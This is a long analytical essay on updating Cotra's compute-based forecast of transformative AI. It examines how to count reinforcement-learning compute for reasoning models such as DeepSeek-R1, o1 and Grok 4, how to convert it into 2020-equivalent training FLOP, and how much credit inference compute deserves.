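At the high end, *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. The report concludes that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at the leading laboratories, but one specialised coding model isn't enough evidence for that. A high ratio may reflect a small base model as much as a large RL run, and the comparison may refer to chip time.

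xAI's statement about Grok 4 has the same ambiguity. A slide at the model's launch in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If xAI meant FLOP, RL was half of the total. If it meant chip time, and RL ran at a third or a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, RL was 20 to 25%.

OpenAI has given the ratio of training compute between two of its reasoning models, but no absolute amount. When it announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1, it showed a graph of scores on a mathematics competition in which o3 had ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the graph's compute axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph scored about 25% with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3, and a model could not have reached that score if this were all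 the compute used to train it.

### What outsiders have estimated

Epoch AI based its estimate of o1's RL compute on R1 because the two models had similar scores. It cited an estimate by Ege Erdil that R1's RL took about 6e23 FLOP and 2 trillion tokens, or about 20% of the compute for V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's figures rule this out. Even if every R1-Zero rollout had reached the maximum permitted length, the total would have been 210 billion tokens, about a tenth of Erdil's token figure. The whole project used 147,000 GPU-hours, which would have yielded only 5.2e23 FLOP even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed. A better figure for R1 is around 3e22 FLOP, or 1% of pretraining compute, and any estimate for o1 or o3 that starts from R1 should be lowered accordingly. OpenAI's models may still have used far more, since Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger than R1.

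The correction fits what Amodei wrote in January 2025, that RL spending was small at every company and that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. At $2 a GPU-hour, R1 cost $294,000, which is within that range.

Epoch AI also made estimates for two models whose developers had published some details. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Epoch AI converted to roughly 1e23 FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining of the Llama model it came from. That assumes 30% utilisation, so the true figure is probably lower. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for only 90 RL steps, with 64 problems a step and eight attempts at each. At a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt, this gives 460 million tokens and about 4e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining. (Epoch AI used 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out writing the rollouts; including it raises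 the figure to 5e19.)

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP in total, which made it the largest known training run at the time of the estimate. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on xAI's often vague public statements, is 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million. The FLOP and GPU-hour figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. Large-scale training typically averages 30 to 40%, and RL is slower. Unless xAI did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, either the FLOP figure is too high or the GPU-hour figure is too low.

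| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% of GPU-hours, about 1% of FLOP | Disclosed hours; FLOP calculated from disclosed steps and an assumed length |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of cost, including other post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, unit unclear | Disclosed by Cursor, as Digital Applied reports |
| Grok 4 | About 100% of chip time or of FLOP | xAI's slide |
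| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of FLOP | Epoch AI, from disclosed hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Epoch AI, from disclosed steps |
| GPT-5 | 10 to 200% of FLOP | Outside estimate, no disclosure |

The high shares all come from the least documented models, but they are plausible. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 and then have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

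Even a high RL share makes a limited difference to total physical compute. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out understates the total by a factor of two. If RL uses twice as much, the factor is three, or about half an order of magnitude. Cotra's combined trends produce that much growth in a little over a year.

### When a newer model seems to have used less

GPT-5 is the model most likely to mislead someone updating the forecast. OpenAI had increased training compute by about a factor of 100 with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing this pattern would have meant 1e27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Outside estimates put GPT-5 at roughly 5e25 FLOP in total, compared with more than 1e26 for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. A chart of the compute used in final training runs would therefore show OpenAI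 moving further from transformative AI, even though its models were improving.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how compute was split between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though the saving varies by benchmark. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, because doing the same on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, data and time than it had.

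Adding the missing RL therefore doesn't solve the puzzle, because Epoch AI's comparison already includes post-training and GPT-5 still comes out lower. It is a mistake to treat a FLOP of RL as equal to a FLOP of pretraining, since the first FLOPs of RL were evidently worth much more. That advantage may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that increasing RL tenfold brings only about the same gain as increasing inference threefold.

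A count of final runs also leaves out some of the compute. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's total computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, and that roughly half of that year's compute went to research and training. A developer whose largest run shrinks while its research budget nearly doubles is probably spending more on experiments, synthetic data or models it never releases. If a larger model generated training data for GPT-5, some of that spending would count toward GPT-5's total under the rule for teachers.

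Phi-4-reasoning shows the effect of synthetic data more clearly. Microsoft first trained it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. It then scored well on reasoning benchmarks after almost no RL, which would be surprising without that earlier training. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was likewise trained on R1's output before its own RL began. A strong result from a small RL run is therefore a reason to check whether the model was first trained on another model's output.

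A lower compute count is sometimes correct, even for a better model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 2.5e24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3's. Its base model beats that of V3.2, which descends from V3 and had further pretraining, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. RL can't explain a difference between two base models, so the physical count shouldn't be adjusted, and the improvement should be included in the allowance for algorithmic progress since 2020.

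## Converting reinforcement-learning compute into 2020-algorithm FLOP

A physical count of RL compute can't be used directly in Cotra's forecast, because her unit is the computation a result would take with 2020 training methods. Her formula handles RL through the effective horizon H, which comes from an argument about how models learn, and counts each stretch of one horizon as one data point. The alternative is to use benchmark scores to estimate the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit as the RL.

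### Counting by effective horizon

Cotra's training requirement rises in proportion to H. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every token, while a model that is scored only after an hour-long game uses an hour of computation for each piece of feedback. In an online discussion of the report, Cotra said she would expect training to take twice the compute if someone inserted a blank frame between every two frames of a video game. She agreed with a reader that the relationship might not be proportional on real tasks. She said this doubt had led her to put more weight on short horizons, and also on the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any anchor predicts.

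The horizon length, H, affects the training requirement. The developer's RL compute goes into the total without being multiplied by H, because a rollout of 10,000 tokens already takes about 10,000 times the compute of a single token, and multiplying by H would count its length twice. An update still has to choose which H to use for the requirement it compares with that total. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and her range for H, from one second to 32 years, spans nine orders of magnitude.

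Cotra treats every order of magnitude within each of her three horizon-length bands as equally likely, which gives medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. She expected short-horizon models to be useful for customer service, routine coding and looking up papers, and thought they could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour. She was much less sure that they could be transformative.

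Cotra's case for the long band starts from how slowly models learn. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI trained its Dota bot on 7,000 years of Dota, while professional players need a few years of practice. The standard training algorithm had not become much more efficient in decades, and she doubted that researchers could hand-design one that learns as efficiently as a person. They would instead have to use the standard algorithm to search for a model with its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Her long horizons come from evolution, which carried out a search of this kind over generations of months or years.

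Cotra calls this a "naive" default. Such training might involve a population of agents that compete and cooperate in a simulated world for subjective years per episode, or a model that works for years on a theorem before a person judges the result. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, thought that even the hardest scientific work would need a shorter horizon. If a scientist takes a year of 40-hour weeks to produce one data point, the horizon is about 2,000 hours, or 7e6 seconds. That is near the bottom of the long band, and Shah considered it a very conservative overestimate.

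### The video-game example

Cotra's example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person shows how the formula treats meta-learning. She set the horizon at one hour because people take several hours to get good at a new game. She based the model's size on her guess that it must be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, which has about 1e12 synapses.

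Her total of 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million, is 6.5e10 data points times 3.6e14 FLOP each. The misprinted formula has 1e11 in place of the 3e9 parameters and gives nearly $4 billion, about 17 times too much.

The model would play for about 7 million years in total. Cotra argued that meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020 because nobody would spend $200 million on a model that was good at learning new video games. She also used the example as evidence against the genome anchor. If the number of data points depended on the size of a mouse's genome instead of its brain, the same model would cost under $3 million, and somebody would probably have built it.

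### Why horizons might prove shorter

Cotra gave the long band only 15% of the weight because she saw many ways to avoid training on long horizons. Besides human graders and simple long-horizon skills, she pointed to work that comes in short episodes, such as an investor's assessment of a new company. For other tasks, a model might only need to act at the start of an episode, and the environment could then run with little compute until the consequences were clear. Skills learned on small problems may also extend to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. She thought building the infrastructure to use these methods would take years, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate version of her model would shift probability towards short horizons over time.

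The idea closest to what developers later did was to compose short steps of reasoning. Cotra's example is somebody deciding whether to sell a company. The consequences take years to appear, but the person reaches the decision in steps that take seconds, such as "the offer is good because the company isn't worth that much" and "it isn't worth that much because it would need many more users." Combining these steps and training the model to imitate the result would turn a long-horizon problem into a short-horizon one. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way, by searching many moves ahead and training the network to predict what the search would choose.

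Reasoning models follow this scheme only partly. R1-Zero learned to write long chains of short steps, and DeepSeek trained R1 on chains that had reached correct answers. But R1-Zero was scored only at the end of a chain, so its horizon was the whole chain rather than a single step. The finished model also writes out its reasoning each time, whereas Cotra imagined a model that had learned to go straight to the answer.

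Shah roughly estimated how much compute short-horizon pretraining could save on a task with a horizon seven orders of magnitude longer than that of the pretraining task. A larger model carries over more of what it learned in pretraining, so a developer could pretrain an oversized model and then need fewer long-horizon data points, which take much more compute each. But with Cotra's exponent, a model c times larger takes c^1.8 times as much compute to pretrain. Shah took the amount of carry-over from a published scaling law for transfer between tasks and solved for the model size that minimised total compute. This saved a little over one order of magnitude, which would leave the long-horizon task needing hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as the short one. He described the calculation as bogus because nobody knew whether the scaling law would hold for such different tasks.

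### What RL has needed in practice

R1-Zero provides a test of Cotra's formula for data requirements because its horizon was close to the one in the video-game example. Cotra counts GPT-3's 300 billion tokens as 3,000 years of reading, or about three tokens per subjective second, so a 10,000-token rollout lasts a little under an hour. Her formula requires 4.8e11 data points for a model with 37 billion active parameters, whereas DeepSeek used 5.3 million rollouts.

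Two studies of smaller models give similar comparisons. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. They describe the batch as 2,048 prompts, which would give about 240 million rollouts at 16 attempts per prompt. If the 2,048 counts attempts instead, as some of their other batch sizes do, the total is about 15 million. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 1.6 million rollouts.

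| Model | Data points by Cotra's formula | Rollouts used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 4.8e11 | 5.3e6 | 90,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 1.4e11 | 1.5e7 to 2.4e8 | 600 to 9,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 2.2e11 | 1.6e6 | 130,000 |

All these models were pretrained, while the formula assumes that every data point is a full horizon long. At face value, pretraining reduced the RL that R1-Zero needed by nearly five orders of magnitude, compared with Shah's figure of one.

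The comparison can also use the average horizon over all of training. Cotra does this for an imaginary agent that must learn to control a complicated body and to keep going left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is hard but gives quick feedback, while learning to keep going left is simple but gives feedback only at the end. With N data points of one step and M of 10,000 steps, the effective horizon is (N + 10,000 × M) / (N + M). For R1-Zero, N is the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and M is 5.3 million rollouts, each about 10,000 tokens long. The average is 1.004 tokens, or about a third of a second.

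The average horizon stays low even if RL grows a lot. As long as pretraining supplies nearly all the data points, the average is roughly one token plus the ratio of RL tokens to pretraining tokens. If a developer used ten times as many tokens for RL as for pretraining, the average horizon would be 11 tokens, or about three and a half seconds. Every model described so far therefore falls at the lower end of Cotra's short band or just below it.

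However, a low average only reflects how developers have trained models so far. Whether they could train a transformative model the same way depends partly on what RL does. If RL mainly gets a model to use abilities it already has, a few million rollouts may be enough for that, but this would be no evidence that a few million rollouts can teach a skill the model didn't learn in pretraining.

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, so R1-Zero's rollouts supplied no more than about 660 kilobytes. The human genome, which Cotra considered as a bound on how much long-horizon behaviour there is to learn, holds 750 megabytes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that the move to RL reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This is much the same inefficiency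 that H represents in Cotra's formula, and it grows as developers move to longer tasks with a single score at the end.

Cheng and colleagues tested directly for new abilities by comparing how often a model solved a problem on its first attempt with how often it solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics, first-attempt accuracy usually rose while the share of problems solved at least once fell, which suggests that RL had concentrated the model on fewer approaches. In equal-sized samples of answers, the number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But on BoxNet, a task the model rarely solved before RL, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

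About an eighth of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 samples from the original model. Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy is new. The researchers also prove that reweighting old strategies can produce gains like those on BoxNet, by making a strategy that was too rare to appear in a thousand attempts common enough to appear.

Chess lets researchers study the effects of RL in more detail, because they can check each move against a chess engine or a known solution. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct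 moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

So RL appears to do more than refine existing abilities, at least occasionally, but most of what these models know comes from pretraining. The evidence supports a short H for problems that have checkable answers and take up to an hour of reasoning. It is much weaker for skills that text doesn't contain and that take months to judge, such as running a research programme. In 2022 Cotra changed her mind about what a transformative model must be able to do, and her newer view gives such skills less weight, though still some.

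Agents trained by RL alone show how much pretraining reduces the need for experience. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.44 in one game and 0.43 in the other. The rest of the added compute goes into experience, so experience grows with roughly the 1.3 power of model size, where Cotra assumes 0.8. That difference would add two and a half orders of magnitude to the training requirement between her video-game model and her transformative one, which has 100,000 times as many parameters.

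These experiments don't justify extrapolating that far. The largest run used 1e19 FLOP, and in Craftax the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute. For this reason, the Google DeepMind researchers argue that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments. But the result is still a reason for caution in applying Cotra's constants, which come mostly from supervised learning, to a model that would have to learn mainly by RL.

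### What reasoning training was worth in pretraining

Compute-equivalent gain avoids the question of horizons. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures it for individual algorithms by retraining a small version of GPT-2 with and without each one. A gain of 2 means the model reaches the same prediction error with half the compute. Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training using published scores.

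The method appears in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which fits an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. The paper uses this curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. It then divides that estimate by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on, to get the gain. The gain was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

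Epoch AI repeated this for other versions of o1, for o3, and for two sets of competition mathematics problems. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training. The estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. Epoch AI also produced the earlier estimate that developers could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, so that estimate shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

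Only part of the gain comes from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI used this to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of writing more tokens before answering. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain is roughly a factor of 3 from training and a factor of 3 from longer thinking. This split probably overstates training's share, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

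Epoch AI points out other weaknesses. There were few models to fit a curve to, the benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and nobody outside the companies knows which base models they used. The curve also does not account for other algorithmic progress between successive GPT models, which could make the estimate too low. Epoch AI could not do the calculation for DeepSeek, the developer with the best compute disclosures, because there were too few models and V3 had already learned some reasoning from an earlier R1.

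The value of each RL FLOP, measured in pretraining FLOP, is the gain from RL minus one, divided by the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. Suppose RL improves a model as much as tripling its pretraining compute would, a gain of 3. If RL added 1% to pretraining compute, as it did for R1, each RL FLOP would be worth 200 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied took less than 20% more training compute than their base models, and at 20% each RL FLOP would be worth 10. If RL used as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each would be worth 2. A conversion factor estimated from o1 therefore can't be applied to the much larger RL runs that followed, unless the gain grew as fast as the compute.

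### How the returns change with scale

The gain has almost certainly not grown that fast. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how performance depends on RL compute. They describe it with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, R₀ is its share at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is how sharply the curve rises. The paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, more RL compute on the same problems barely raises R.

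The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. But its ceiling depends on the training recipe. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and allowing longer reasoning raised it too. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result while using a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling also applies to only one collection of problems, so it doesn't limit what RL could achieve with harder ones.

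Cheng and colleagues found that a developer may not be able to tell in advance that performance will level off. Up to step 200 of their runs, the levelling curve and a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, fitted almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable on mathematics but poor on coding and planning. A forecast of TAI would need to extrapolate by several orders of magnitude, much further than the roughly twofold increase in this study.

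Ord's estimate for frontier models is much more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to argue that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. A web version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends this to pretraining. Other estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would correspond to a millionfold increase in RL.

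By that rule, ten times as much RL compute has the same effect as 2.2 times as much pretraining compute. When RL was 1% of the total, a tenfold increase was efficient because it raised total compute by less than a tenth. Once RL matches pretraining, the next tenfold increase adds nine times the compute used for pretraining, but has the same effect as slightly more than doubling pretraining. Each added RL FLOP is then worth about an eighth of a pretraining FLOP. If the rule held throughout, the best split would be a quarter of the compute on RL and three quarters on pretraining.

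The rule rests on very little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds Ord's framing useful but calls the evidence on RL scaling thin. It also says that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The published graphs show scores on a few benchmarks, and a model that already solves most of the problems on a benchmark has little room to improve its score.

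Results from chess suggest that no fixed rule will work. Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL together, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. Models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token count. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A billion-parameter language model, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, also gained more from each increase in RL compute after longer pretraining.

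This makes it hard to use a single exchange rate, but it partly explains why early reasoning models improved so quickly. Their developers had spent years improving pretraining and had devoted almost no resources to RL, so the first RL runs started from strong models at a stage when additional RL still produced large gains. The same amount of RL on a 2020 model would presumably have been worth far less.

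### Where the conversion goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to count reasoning training twice, as compute and as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability, so learning to train models to reason is software progress. If an annual rate of progress is estimated from benchmark scores that include those of reasoning models, it already includes the gain from reasoning training.

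Suppose a developer uses 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and another 1e26 for RL, and reasoning training is worth a factor of 3. If the rate of progress is measured on benchmarks, the input should be the physical total of 2e26 FLOP, because the rate already includes the gain from reasoning. If the rate is measured only on how well models predict text, it largely misses that gain, so the input should be 3e26 FLOP, which is the pretraining compute times 3, without adding the RL FLOP again. Multiplying the physical total by 3 and then applying the benchmark rate counts the gain twice and triples the answer. With the full factor of 10, this mistake would bring the forecast forward by about two and a half years on Cotra's original trends.

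Researchers disagree about how much of the gain counts as progress. In a discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant lists reasoning training among the reasons that a measured rate of progress might be too high. Another replies that nobody would exclude the transformer, the network design behind current language models, from a study of earlier progress just because later models were more likely to use it. The second participant concedes that reasoning models use more compute each time they run, so some of the compute apparently saved in training may instead be used when the model runs.

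The gain also depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI found that one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on competition mathematics as on science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one on creative writing and one on identifying where a photograph was taken. The tasks that benefit most tend to have answers a program can check, and such tasks are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work. The gain can even be below 1, since Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics made models worse at some other tasks. They also found that, on many of those tasks, the same training data improved one model and made another worse.

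The relevant task for an update is whichever one would make AI transformative. If that is automating AI research, reinforcement learning probably helps a lot with coding and experiments that have measurable results, but it may help much less with choosing which experiments to run. A weighted average of benchmark gains hides this difference, and the slowest-improving part of the job could determine when AI can do the whole job. It would be reasonable to use a factor of 3 for training on checkable work and a factor of 1 for the rest, and see how much the forecast changes.

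A more fundamental problem is that 2020-style pretraining might not reproduce what RL achieves, however much compute it uses. Epoch AI warns that a large gain can imply a "purely fictional" amount of pretraining, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Developers could generate more text, but that would probably change how performance scales. The fitted curve also flattens near the top, so a few extra points on a benchmark can correspond to an enormous increase in compute, and a score above the curve's maximum doesn't correspond to any amount of compute. A gain of 1,000 estimated from a nearly solved benchmark therefore mostly reflects the shape of the curve.

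A gain measured at one scale may not hold at another. Epoch AI distinguishes algorithms that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on compute. Layer normalisation, a technique for stabilising training, is of the first kind. Reasoning training looks like the second, because the chess models' returns depended heavily on pretraining.

The comparison may not need to exclude RL, though. Cotra defines her requirement as what researchers of 2020 could achieve with two to five years to work out a design. RL on language models already existed in 2020, her report describes composing short steps of reasoning, and OpenAI released o1 four years later. On that reading, reasoning training is a 2020 method that nobody had yet developed, and adding a compute-equivalent gain would double-count progress that her starting point already allows for. RL compute should then enter the total without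 adjustment, and the success of reasoning models would be a reason to move weight from the medium and long bands to the short one.

That is probably the better convention for most updates, because the choice of band matters much more than the exchange rate. Moving from the medium band to the short one lowers the median requirement by about three and a half orders of magnitude, while a factor of 3 for reasoning training is only half an order of magnitude. Someone who prefers compute-equivalent gain can still use it, but shouldn't also shift the weights in response to reasoning models' strong results on the same benchmarks.

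## Deciding how much credit inference compute deserves

Inference inside a training run already counts as training compute, so the remaining question is how to count the compute used to run the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects on policy depend crucially on whether inference grows during training or after it. Running a finished model doesn't change its parameters, so this compute has no obvious place in a count of training FLOP. But it can make the same model more capable, which lets developers reach a given level of performance with a smaller training run.

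### How a model turns compute into better answers

A developer can let a model reason for longer, giving it room to split a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's chart for o1 as showing that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, so the chart shows how the score rose with relative increases in compute but not how much compute was used.

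A developer can also run many independent attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance if p is 1%, but only a 1% chance if p is 0.01%. The average over a benchmark rises more gradually than the chance on any one problem, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes this to the many very hard problems that the model almost never solves. The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is right.

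Agents, which are models that use tools and act on the results, can use extra compute to take more steps. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes tests on 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and finds that long runs behave differently from repeated attempts. Successful runs at the same task use fairly similar numbers of tokens, so an agent limited to far fewer will nearly always fail, however many times it restarts.

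### Measurements at large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured these effects with unusually large budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

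AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain from a larger token budget as a time horizon like METR's, but for a success rate of 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened frontier models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, the 20-fold increase in tokens was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Any fixed credit for inference will therefore go out of date.

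McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study of other kinds of work, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on each task, and in five of those runs they told it whether its answers were right. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and wrote summaries of their earlier work when they ran short of space. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

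The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above evaluators' typical budget. The last column is a new calculation that puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Increase in token limit | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
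| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because the limit was raised only slightly. This also explains why AISI reports much larger gains on software tasks, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of the usual range. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

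### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if another tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On TerminalBench and AISI's hacking tasks, every model was still improving at the limit. A flat curve may partly reflect the test setup, because the researchers used one simple agent program throughout.

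METR (2026) thinks that on most current tasks, an agent's returns to further spending diminish faster than a person's. AISI found a similar limit in the cost per success, which falls at first as the budget grows and then rises. It attributes the rise to runs that continue after a fatal mistake or on a problem the model can't solve.

AISI thinks the gains are largest where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A failed test gives the agent a reason to keep going. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether it was right and 9 when they didn't. Without that feedback, models usually stopped by repeating themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model could run code, the gains were much closer, at 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

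Even the gains without feedback are somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Parallel attempts have the same problem. Splitting one budget between ten attempts raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, but only if somebody could pick out the good reply. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate from 63% to 65%, and some of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt.

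In a forecast of transformative AI, credit given to inference compute based on coding or hacking results shouldn't extend to work that nobody can check quickly. An update to the forecast can account for these results by giving inference compute no credit, converting it into an equivalent amount of training compute, or keeping it in a separate budget.

### Giving inference no credit

Leaving inference compute out most closely matches Cotra's test of affordability. It is also less severe than it sounds, because she already assumes that a transformative model uses a lot of compute when it runs. A model with 1e11 active parameters performs about 2e11 FLOP per token. At three tokens per subjective second, it performs 6e11 FLOP per subjective second, about 17,000 times less than her F of 1e16. Long reasoning only brings a model closer to the running compute she expected until it makes up that difference.

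The drawback is that Cotra's training requirement then stays fixed even if developers can replace some of the training with inference, which would make the forecast date too late. The size of the error depends on how well inference substitutes for training.

### Converting inference at an exchange rate

The second approach multiplies training compute by m^r. Here m is the factor by which inference per task exceeds some baseline, such as answering without extended reasoning, and r is the number of orders of magnitude of training that one order of magnitude of inference replaces. Only inference per task counts, because serving more customers uses more compute without making the model more capable.

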